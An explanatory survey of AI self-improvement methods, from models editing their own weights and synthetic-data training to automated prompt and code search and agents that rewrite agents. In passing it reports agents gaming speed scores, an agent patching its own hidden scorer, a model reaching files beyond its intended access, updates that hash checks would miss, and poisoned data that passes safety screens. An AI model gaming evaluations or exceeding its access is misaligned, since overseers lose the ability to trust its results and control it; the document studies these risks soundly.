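People still made most of the decisions behind the result. They chose mathematics as the goal, supplied the answer key, set the limits, paid for the chips, started each session and wrote the rule by which a submitted edit replaces the previous one. The model chose the edit and judged whether it was worth submitting. The loop is human-initiated by the definition used here.

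A model in an ordinary chat service can't open the file that holds its weights, even if it would be good at editing them. To let the model edit itself, an operator would have to connect it to a copy of its weights, let it run the edited copy, provide problems with known answers, and give it a way to put the new version into service. The researchers argue that self-rewriting needs only what serving a model needs. That is roughly true of the computation, but serving a model doesn't involve answer keys or write access.

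Anyone with enough hardware can make those connections for an open-weight model, but only the provider can make them for a closed one. The study gives no evidence that a commercial service has done so, and it recommends that a person confirm every new version before use.

A model can also have more access than researchers intended. In the first set of sessions, the model's code could read other files on the machine, including the researchers' own software. The researchers checked all 573 code runs and found that no model had opened a weight file, a damage record or a test problem, although the 2B model had loaded part of the session software and created an empty folder next to it. They sealed the Python session for the later runs.

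### Updates that leave the released file unchanged

If an operator did allow updates, its model would soon differ from the one it tested and documented. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep the original as a fixed reference. Its subtitle describes models that "update their own weights", but researchers pick the facts and gradient descent writes them into the weights, so the model doesn't choose the change.

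The method uses a gap left by compression. Many released models store each weight as one of 16 codes, together with a scale shared by a block of weights. Suppose neighbouring codes stand for 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Any value between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to the middle code, so the server can run the model with 0.33 instead of 0.3, and compressing that weight again with the same scale still gives the same code. Liu and colleagues call this interval a cell. Their formula for the weight in use is

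weight in use = stored value + room × t

where the room is the distance from the stored value to the nearer edge of the cell, less a small safety margin, and t is a number between −1 and 1. Training adjusts t and nothing else, so it can't push a weight out of its cell, apart from rare rounding errors.

The method changes the model's behaviour without altering the released codes and scales. The update is stored in a separate file that the operator can remove. For a 27-billion-weight model, the codes take up 12.2 gigabytes and the update takes up 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes. The method wrote between 83% and 99% of a set of real facts into published models.

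The room for new facts is limited, though. When Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model on six sets of facts, one after another, while replaying old material, the model kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier set. But in one run, its recall of each new set, measured just after training, fell from 76% for the first set to 38% for the last. They also had to compress the updated weights again every second set to make more room. Each compression produces a new file, so the released file stays the same only between compressions.

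Anyone who hashed only the released file would conclude that the model had not changed, even though the version serving users had different weights. Liu and colleagues state that test results for the released model don't apply to the updated one.

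## Training data written by models

A model can influence later weights without access to any weight file if a developer trains a model on text it wrote. When the text is used to train a different model, researchers usually call this distillation, and they call the model that wrote the text the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. A weak student can gain from a strong teacher, but it is less obvious how a model could gain from its own output, which contains only what it can already produce.

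### Written instructions and answers

When OpenAI first released GPT-3, it was good at continuing text and bad at following instructions. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had the model write the examples it needed. They and their labmates first wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and a worked example. A program then did the following:

1. It showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, six by people and two by the model, and collected new ones.
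2. It asked GPT-3 to write worked examples of each new task.
3. It discarded instructions that overlapped too much with existing ones, along with malformed or contradictory examples.
4. It added the remaining tasks to the pool.

This produced 52,445 instructions. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on them raised its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by word overlap with reference answers. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on data from people, scored 40.8.

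One of the researchers checked 200 of the examples and found only 54% valid in every part. Training on them still helped, probably because GPT-3 mainly needed to learn the form of an answer, which even incorrect examples could show. Before fine-tuning, it tended to ramble instead of stopping once it had answered. The team chose the seed tasks, the filters and the mixture, and nothing in the loop checked whether an answer was true.

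### Critiques guided by written principles

In the version of Anthropic's Constitutional AI that Bai, Kadavath and colleagues published in 2022, a model answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. A program then picked one of 16 written principles at random and prompted the model to criticise its answer by that principle and rewrite it. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewrites.

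In a second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a judge model estimated the probability that the first fitted a principle better than the second. Another model learned to predict these probabilities, along with people's judgements of which answers were more helpful. Its predictions served as the reward for reinforcement learning.

The researchers chose the principles, in what they describe as a fairly ad hoc way, and the model applied them. Using a short human-written text to determine a very large number of labels saves a lot of work, but if the model misreads a principle, it may make the same mistake thousands of times.

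### Solutions that a checker accepts

When a question has a known answer, a program can judge the model's output. In STaR, a method that Zelikman, Wu and colleagues published in 2022, a model writes out its reasoning, and a program compares the final answer with an answer key and keeps the reasoning only if the two match. If the answer is wrong, the program gives the model the right one and prompts it for reasoning that leads to it. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on all the reasoning that passed, then used the fine-tuned model to write the next round's data. A model with 6 billion weights scored 72.5% on a test of everyday reasoning, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times its size.

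The new information came from the questions and the answer key, which people wrote. The key covers only the final answer, and a random guess on a question with five options matches it one time in five, so some bad reasoning gets into the data.

Since 2025, developers have mostly trained reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which lets a model learn from its failures as well as its successes. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, made the approach famous, and *LongZero* (2026) calls it the standard recipe for reasoning. Suppose a model answers a problem ten times, and a checker gives 1 to the three correct answers and 0 to the rest. The average is 0.3, so each correct answer is 0.7 above it and each wrong one is 0.3 below. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, rescales these differences and uses them to make answers above the average more probable and answers below it less probable. If all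 ten answers pass or all ten fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

DeepSeek also used the results to create training text for other models. It collected about 800,000 examples, most of them filtered reasoning, and fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on them. The smaller models benefited from the checker even though their fine-tuning didn't require running it.

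*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, describes a current version of checked training. The team trained separate copies of its largest model in five areas, including web search and scientific reasoning, and used a verifier to score the outcomes. It then merged the copies' weights into one model. The team also wrote programs to check 37 types of constraint, such as a word limit or a fixed number of paragraphs. When a prompt included such constraints, the team kept a response as training data only if it met all of them.

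### Problems the model sets itself

All of these methods still need somebody to supply at least the first few problems. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both sets and solves programming puzzles. It writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program on that input to get the output. The model then tries to work out the program, the input or the output from the other two, and Python checks its solution.

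The model is rewarded for good puzzles as well as good solutions. The reward for a puzzle is zero if all attempts to solve it succeed or all fail. Otherwise it is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed. A puzzle that the model solves once in eight attempts gets 0.875, and one that it solves seven times gets 0.125. After training only on code puzzles, one 7-billion-weight model scored 10.9 points higher on average in mathematics, and a variant specialised in code scored 15.2 points higher. "Zero data" means that the training used no outside problems. Zhao and colleagues still chose the puzzle types, the rewards and Python as the checker, and the models had already learned from human text in their original training.

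Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without the outside checker. They made two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. The Solver tries each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. With p for the share of attempts that give that answer, the Challenger's reward is

1 − 2 × |p − ½|

less a penalty for problems that resemble each other. The reward is 1 when half the answers agree and 0.2 when nine in ten do. The Solver then trains on problems where between three and seven of its ten answers matched the label.

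Three rounds of R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.9, surprisingly close to the 50.6 from training on problems with human-made labels. Absolute Zero has a better checker but reached 46.4 in the same comparison, perhaps because it trains on code and the benchmarks test mathematics.

But the labels got worse. Huang and colleagues compared samples of them with GPT-4o's answers and found 79% correct after the first round, 69% after the second and 63% after the third. The rules make this likely because they favour problems on which the Solver's answers differ, and a label on such a problem may rest on as few as three votes out of ten.

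Performance also fell after a few rounds. A model with 0.6 billion weights peaked after one round, and the 4-billion-weight model peaked after three. Bad labels can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini graded 71% of the smaller model's labels as correct when it began to decline, while the larger model didn't decline until only 49% were. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models were also losing diversity by training on their own output.

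The researchers again set the terms by choosing mathematics, writing the rewards and filters, and telling the Challenger to aim for problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), an overview on the Chinese news site Huxiu, classes this approach as self-training rather than full recursive self-improvement, because the model changes what it studies but not how it learns. That seems right, since the training algorithm stays the same from round to round.

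### How much of a current model's data is synthetic

Synthetic data now makes up a large part of some models' main training. For four of the K2-Horizon models, it was about 10 trillion of 22 trillion tokens, or 45%. The true share may be higher, because the 10 trillion may not include synthetic tokens from the public web datasets in the corpus. About three quarters of the tokens the team kept from those datasets are synthetic.

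Much of the K2-Horizon data is distillation. The team had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B write solutions, programming tasks, dialogues and essays. Other developers do similar things:

- **Solar Open.** The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) lists 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens in a corpus of 19.7 trillion, or 23%, with the share reaching 64% in later phases. The writers included Solar Pro 2, an earlier model from the same company, so here a model did help to write its successor's data.
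- **Trinity Large.** According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), an outside supplier, DatologyAI, generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text.

The K2 Team left most of this data unverified. It did not compare the mathematical solutions with reference answers or run the code. The team argues that a model learns from each of the thousands of tokens in a document, so if a solution contains "2 + 2 = 5", one token is wrong but the tokens around it are still useful. On this view, discarding every solution with a mistake would waste good material and make the data less varied. The argument is plausible when a strong teacher model writes the data, but it is probably weaker when a model trains on its own mistakes over many rounds.

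The team worried more about repetition. GPT-OSS ended 73% of its programming tasks with "Good luck!", which the team had to remove. To add variety, the team built each prompt from a random programming concept, a snippet of real code, and settings for difficulty, style and subject. For essays, it had the model work from retrieved web documents. It then measured variety by compressing the results, because repetitive text compresses better. The final essays came close to ordinary web text on this measure, unlike an earlier version made without these techniques.

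The K2 Team also chose the data mixture, by training 33 small models on each of three candidates and extrapolating to larger sizes. The candidate that did best at 1.5 billion weights was forecast to do worst at 32 billion, so the team picked one with more web text.

### Model collapse

A simple statistical example shows why repetition is a danger. Let the "model" be a bell curve, or normal distribution, with a mean and a variance σ², which measures its spread. To train it, fit it to n numbers by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those numbers most probable:

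mean = (1/n) Σ xᵢ

variance = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − mean)²

The numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance is too small on average, by a factor of (n − 1)/n. Now draw n new numbers from the fitted curve, throw the old ones away, and fit again. After t rounds the expected variance is

σ² × ((n − 1)/n)ᵗ

With n = 10 and 20 rounds, this is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, so on average about 12% of the variance remains. A few runs that keep much more raise that average, and a typical run keeps only about 1%. The mean also drifts, so the curve ends up both narrow and in the wrong place. Larger samples slow the process. With n = 1,000, about 98% of the variance remains after 20 rounds.

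Dividing by n − 1 instead of n would correct the average variance across runs, but a typical run would still lose about 90% of its variance in 20 rounds. Chance gains don't make up for chance losses, because a variance that falls by half and then rises by half ends at three quarters of where it started.

Models trained on text written by models lose rare information first. If a fact appears in one of every 1,000 sentences, a sample of 1,000 sentences misses it 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample can't learn it.

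Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse famous in 2024. They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia text, had it generate text to replace the original, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept 10% of the original data in each round, the models degraded much less.

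Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers don't normally throw their old data away. To see why this matters, hold the spread of the bell curve fixed and estimate only its mean. If each new batch replaces the last, every fit adds a fresh error with variance σ²/n, and after t fits the total is tσ²/n. If the batches accumulate, the newest is only 1/t of the data at fit t, which divides its error by t and the variance of that error by t². The total is then

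σ²/n × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The sum in brackets stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, however long the process runs. With n = 10 and 20 fits, replacing the data gives a variance of 2σ², and accumulating it gives 0.16σ². Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of this form for linear regression and found the same pattern in language models. The bound keeps the damage from growing without limit in these settings, but it doesn't make the model better than one good fit to the original data.

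Verification can make synthetic data more useful for training. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a verified subset of synthetic data worked better than training on all of it, and in some settings better than training on the full human-written dataset. But for linear regression, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows that filtering can help or hurt, depending on the amount of synthetic data, the verifier's bias and how strictly it selects.

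*Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that an imperfect verifier moves the collapse instead of preventing it, because the model drifts towards whatever the verifier accepts. It gives a bound on the harm:

true reward ≥ verifier's reward − C × √(2ε)

C is the largest possible reward, and ε measures how far the verifier departs from the truth. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.02, the gap can be as large as 0.2, so a model that scores 0.9 with the verifier is guaranteed a true score of only 0.7.

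### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even varied and correct data can pass on traits the developer didn't intend. Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can pick up another model's preferences from data that never mentions them. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard anything that isn't a number and fine-tune a student model on the rest. In one case, the student named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning.

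A model with two weights and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows how this could happen. Let the input (1, 0) stand for the question about animals and (1, 1) for the number task, and let teacher and student both start with weights of (1, 1). Training the teacher to favor owls raises its answer to the animal question from 1 to 3 and changes its weights to (3, 1). The teacher now outputs 4 on the number task, while the student outputs 2. Training the student to match the teacher's 4 by gradient descent moves both of the student's weights equally, to (2, 2). This also raises the student's answer to the animal question from 1 to 2, although the student never trained on that question.

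A student that started at (0, 6) would output 6 on the number task. Learning to output 4 would take it to (−1, 5), and its answer to the animal question would fall from 0 to −1, away from the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues proved that, in general, if the student and teacher start from the same weights, a small enough gradient step on the teacher's outputs doesn't move the student away from the teacher.

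The effect is fragile, and researchers have found several ways to lose it:

- **Another model family.** In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), numbers from an OLMo model that loved cats left a Qwen student choosing cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before.
- **Altered data.** Shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal, according to earlier experiments that *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reviews.
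- **A different prompt.** Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained a Qwen student with its standard instructions in the prompt. It mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with those instructions and 12.9% without them.
- **The wrong kind of update.** Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the adapter's rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

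But the title of Nief's paper probably goes too far. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) got the effect while training all 160 million weights of a model. They also found weak transfer between models with different starting weights. When teacher and student began as the same model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than any control student, with a median increase among them of 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% of students did, with a median increase among them of 0.8 points.

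Tang and colleagues found that transfer was more consistent when the teacher supplied its probabilities for each token of the student's own text, a form of distillation that developers increasingly use. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, passed a trait to a student through a judge model's rewards alone, but this worked for only some traits and students.

These results matter most to developers who train one copy of a model on another copy's output, and less to those who use text from an unrelated model. Deliberate attacks are a separate worry. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

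### What has to come from outside

Processing a dataset can't add information about its source, a result known in information theory as the data-processing inequality. A model that trains only on its own samples therefore can't learn a fact about the world that its earlier data didn't contain, such as yesterday's election result.

However, the theorem does not account for the work of extracting information, which leaves a lot of room for models to improve. The K2 Team appended questions to web pages, such as how often the letter g occurs, and had a program compute the answers. As the team points out, this added no information, but a model can still learn to count from it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself. Its outside information was the rules of the game, which fit on a page and determine who has won.

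A loop can sometimes improve a model even without a checker. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and scatters its other answers over many wrong ones. A vote among its answers picks the right one, and training on it makes the model more reliable. This is presumably how R-Zero gained in its early rounds. But if the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 50% of the time, the vote picks the wrong one and training reinforces it, and nobody can tell the two cases apart from the votes alone.

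A checker can add useful information to model-written training data with only a yes-or-no verdict. The verdict carries one bit if half the answers pass, and about 0.54 bits on average if one in eight does. That is far less than a page of text carries, but it bears directly on the model's mistakes. The verdict doesn't have to come from a person. In Absolute Zero it comes from Python, and elsewhere it could come from a laboratory instrument or, as with Composer, from the reactions of live users.

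However, no checker can establish that a problem is worth solving. R-Zero rewards its Challenger for writing problems that the Solver solves only about half the time, whether or not the answers are useful, and the Challenger writes mathematics problems because the researchers instructed it to.

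## Automated search over prompts and code

If a program can score a piece of text, a model can improve that text without any change to the model's own weights. The model repeatedly rewrites the text, and the program keeps the versions that score better. The text might be a prompt, a file of advice, a script that trains another model, or the code of the agent that does the rewriting.

The best-known systems of this kind differ in what they rewrite, but nearly all of them run the same loop:

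1. Score a version that works.
2. Show the version and its results to a language model, which proposes a change.
3. Run the changed version and score it.
4. Keep the change if the score has risen, and otherwise go back.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out.

In training, the gradient gives a direction for every step, whereas here the model proposes changes by trial and error. Most of them fail, and testing each one takes a full run. But the loop can work on things that have no gradient, such as a paragraph of instructions.

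### Prompts

Researchers had automated prompt writing by 2023. Zhou and colleagues had a model propose instructions for a task and kept the ones that scored best. Pryzant and colleagues had a model criticise a prompt's mistakes and then rewrite the prompt, and they kept several top candidates at each step. A later optimiser, MIPROv2, searched for instructions and worked examples together.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) revises prompts using the records of attempts at a task. Each record contains the model's reasoning and tool calls, and often the reason for its score, such as a compiler's error message. Reinforcement learning reduces all this to a number. GEPA gives the record to a model, which identifies what in the prompt caused the problem and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt beats the one it was based on in a small batch of tasks, GEPA scores it on a larger validation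 set and adds it to a pool of candidates.

One of the prompts was for writing a second search query after reading a summary of the first document found. The original was a single line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's version includes instructions to search for whatever the first document lacks. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

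GEPA sometimes builds on a prompt other than the best one so far. Suppose prompt A solves problems 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only problem 4, and prompt C solves problems 1 and 2. GEPA drops C, because A solves every problem C solves, plus problem 3, but it keeps B, the only prompt that solves problem 4. It then builds on A three times in four and on B one time in four, in proportion to the number of problems on which each is best. On four tasks with Qwen3-8B, this rule gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts, while always building on the best prompt gained about 6.

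The table gives average scores over all six tasks:

| Method | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning on the weights) | 48.9 | not tested |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task and GEPA an average of about 3,900, most of them for validation. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, scoring 38.0 to GEPA's 32.0. Perhaps those problems depend more on skill than on knowing what the task requires, and a prompt can't add much skill. But prompts can be reused on other models. The prompts GEPA had written for Qwen3-8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score to 62.0.

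*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), or ACE, has a model collect advice in a "playbook" instead of rewriting one prompt. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) states the method as a formula:

P_new = Apply(P, Δ), φ_new = φ

P stands for the playbook, Δ for the edits drawn from the latest attempt, and φ for the weights, which don't change. One role attempts the task, a second extracts lessons from the attempt, and a third adds them to the playbook. ACE instructs the third role to add only what is missing and never to regenerate the whole text. This should help prevent the kind of forgetting that GEPA showed when a program rewrote its instructions for one task after another.

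The playbook can grow long. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) found that ACE's released code only appended entries, without effective pruning, and had to cap the playbook at 100 entries. The formula also has no equivalent of step 4 in the loop, so a wrong lesson can enter the playbook and stay there.

### Code

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the loop to programs. A person supplies a description of the problem, a working initial program, and an evaluator that scores new ones. Gemini models then propose changes to programs from a database, and AlphaEvolve adds the better results to that database.

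AlphaEvolve found a faster way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), this sped up the operation by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Those figures imply that the operation took up only about 5% of training time, so speeding it up could never have saved more than that. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for scheduling data centre jobs that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. These savings are worth a lot of money at Google's scale. A Gemini-based system did help to train Gemini, but it made training slightly faster without making the model better.

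People also had to find the problem. Alexander Novikov, a DeepMind researcher, told VentureBeat that the team looks for critical pieces where a speedup would have the most impact. The work this takes depends on the field. DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

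In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which revises a training script. According to Karpathy (2026), an agent changes the script, trains a small language model for five minutes, checks whether the result has improved, keeps or discards the change, and repeats the process overnight. Garry's List describes the system's three main files. The first prepares the data, and the agent never modifies it. The second is the training script, which has about 630 lines, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains a person's instructions to the agent.

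An early run kept 15 of 83 changes. One of them halved the batch size, which fits more updates into five minutes. A five-minute test favours changes that improve results quickly, and some of those might be useless or harmful in a longer run.

Karpathy's larger experiment partly answers this. Over two days the agent tried about 700 changes on a 12-layer model and kept about 20, even though Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that these changes, applied together to a 24-layer model, cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

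### The best of 700 changes

A search that tries hundreds of changes will find some that look good by luck. Training begins from random numbers, and a validation set is only a sample of possible questions, so two runs of equally good code rarely get the same score.

Suppose that none of 700 changes has any effect, and that each score differs from the true value by normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that one particular change scores more than 3.1 is about 0.00097. The chance that all 700 stay below 3.1 is

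(1 − 0.00097)⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.51

So the best of the 700 typically looks about 3.1 standard deviations better than it is. Someone who had tested only that change would see a result that occurs by chance about once in a thousand tests, and might reasonably take it seriously.

The remedy is to score the winner again on fresh test data with new random seeds. Luck from the first test doesn't carry over, so the useless change gains nothing on average and beats 2 standard deviations only 2.3% of the time. Retesting also corrects the estimate of a real gain. If the changes' true effects vary as much as the noise does, the best score on the first test will be about 4.4, but on average only half of that is real, so the fresh test will give about 2.2.

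Luck can also produce a series of apparent improvements. If all versions are equally good, the tenth score is the highest so far with probability 1/10, the eleventh with probability 1/11, and so on. A loop that keeps every new record would then expect to keep

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

of 700 worthless changes. Karpathy's agent kept about 20, which is more than this kind of luck would explain, and the larger model served as a partly fresh test because it differed in both size and measure.

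In one of GEPA's experiments, a test of following instructions, the variant that always built on the best prompt scored 30.4, below the starting prompt's 36.9. The program returns the prompt with the best validation score, so the returned prompt must have done at least as well as the original on validation. Chance may not be the only cause of the drop, because the test questions could also differ in kind from the validation questions.

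Once a program has used a hidden test to choose among many candidates, the winner's score on that test is biased too. Correcting the bias requires a test that played no part in the choice.

### Agents that rewrite agents

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewrites helped instead of requiring a proof.

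The system began as a simple coding agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed frozen, and only the harness could change. In each round, an agent from the archive read the logs of its own test results, proposed a feature, and added it to its code to create a new agent. If the new agent could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. Agents with higher scores or fewer offspring were more likely to become parents.

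After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes were ones a human engineer might make, such as viewing and replacing parts of a file instead of the whole, or making several attempts and having a model pick the best. The changes also helped when the agent ran on a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19.0% with the first harness and 59.5% with the evolved one.

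Noise was a problem here as well. Zhang and colleagues tested new agents on 10 tasks, then 50 more, and gave only the most promising another 140. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

The company Weco AI built AIDE², announced in July 2026, to improve an agent that does machine learning research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two loops. In the inner loop, the research agent improves code for a set of tasks on a fixed dollar budget, guided by scores it can see. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system then runs the new version on all the tasks, scores its solutions on hidden data, and keeps the version only if its overall score is the highest so far.

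The inner agent started as a stripped-down version of Weco's older AIDE and ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The outer agent was Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, and it ran on Claude Opus 4.7. In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites of the inner agent, and the system accepted seven. The inner agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the production agent's 0.749.

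Seven acceptances prove less than they seem to. By the sum above, 99 rewrites with no effect would be expected to produce about four, and two further runs accepted two and four. The better evidence comes from four benchmarks that played no part in the selection:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Production agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
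| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent clearly beats the one it started from. It also beats the production agent by a large margin on programming contests and probably beats it on weather, where there was only one task and three runs. The differences on the other two benchmarks are within the noise. The grade kept rising between steps 47 and 85, but only the contest score clearly improved on fresh tests.

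Some of the gain came from fixing an obvious weakness in the starting agent, which put its entire history into most of its prompts. In a few runs, the prompts grew until they hit the model's context limit. The final agent uses short summaries instead, and on two of the benchmarks its prompts were about 50 times smaller, which left more money for further attempts. It also divides its effort among five strategies, from cautious edits to complete rewrites, rather than always refining its best solution. GEPA and the Darwin Gödel Machine gained from much the same idea.

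### What the scorer misses

A search loop can only find improvements that its scorer detects. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) points out that progress slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish, and describes a method meant to overcome this limit. The loop will also optimize for bad results if the score rewards them. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's reward, it found a prompt padded with trivia about honey and dolphins that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%.

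Score-gaming, such as Composer's invalid tool calls, is more worrying because nobody asks for it. Srikanth and colleagues tested for it by having agents write faster code for graphics chips. The agents saw how fast their code ran in isolation, and the researchers then measured how much of the speed-up remained in a real training program. The starting agent gamed the score in 55% of 38 cases and the final one in 32%, although the loop never selected for honesty.

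The production agent's rate was 39%, a difference of three cases from the final agent's, which could easily be chance. The drop from 55% is more convincing. Hidden grading is a plausible reason for it, since looking good only on the visible score gives an agent no advantage when it is judged on other data. This protection fails if the visible and hidden tests share a flaw. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, from Recursive, a company that builds such systems, gives clear metrics, low noise and evaluators that can be hardened against gaming as reasons for its choice of benchmarks. Much of AI research lacks these features, and agents have done worse on open-ended questions.

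AIDE²'s final agent also contains a patch to one task's hidden scoring script, which used to crash on every case whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues present this as a repair, and it seems to have been one. But the patch means the agent's code could reach its own scorer, and part of the rise in the grade may come from the script no longer crashing.

### Testing for recursion

An agent that gets better at its job may not get better at improving agents. Researchers can check by having the improved version and its predecessor each run the improvement loop, from the same starting point and on the same budget, and comparing the resulting agents on new tests.

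Most of these systems aren't candidates, because the loop doesn't improve whatever makes the changes. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes a campaign in which a team of people rewrote the harness. GEPA improves prompts but not the fixed instruction a model follows to revise them. Autoresearch improves a small model that doesn't help propose the next change. AlphaEvolve's loop does benefit Gemini, which proposes its changes, but the benefit is saved computing time.

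The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer, because each new agent can edit its own code. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version's gains soon tapered off, while the self-editing system kept improving. Both used the same model, so the improved harness presumably led to better edits. This is evidence for recursion on a small scale, though the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive were fixed.

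Zhang and colleagues also assumed that an agent with a better coding score is better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a mismatch between coding scores and the ability to self-improve, and proposed judging an agent by how well its descendants score. The Darwin Gödel Machine's history also suggests a mismatch, since the line leading to its best agent twice passed through versions that scored worse than their parents.

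In AIDE²'s main run, the improved agents did none of the improving. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next step edits, which is a weaker requirement than Yudkowsky's. They tested the stronger requirement separately, in an "ignition test". The agent from step 47 and the production agent each took the outer role in three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same inner agent. Their average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The step-47 agent got near its final level after about 20 steps and the production agent after about 40, but the researchers call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs, and more would have cost too much.

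Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that Weco placed the system at "Level 1" of its own scale, a sustained improvement that generalises, rather than at the next level, "Ignition". It quotes Weco as saying "we are not near an intelligence explosion with the current system".

Newer designs can change the part of the system that makes the improvements. In *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026), an outer loop writes new search methods for an inner loop. *Harness^2* (2026) also updates the harness that guides future revisions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents as a system in which the procedure for making changes can also be changed. Being able to change the improver doesn't necessarily make it better, so each of these designs would need the same side-by-side test.

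### The decisions people kept

People chose the goal, supplied the scorer and set the budget in every one of these systems. The scorer was an answer key, a benchmark, the loss on held-out text or a stopwatch, and AIDE²'s patch was the only change to a scorer. The budget was a number of attempts, a sum in dollars or a limit of five minutes.

In Karpathy's experiment, a person launched the loop, and an agent then started about 700 training runs, each of which produced new weights for a small model. The agent didn't need approval for each run, but the loop still counts as human-initiated.

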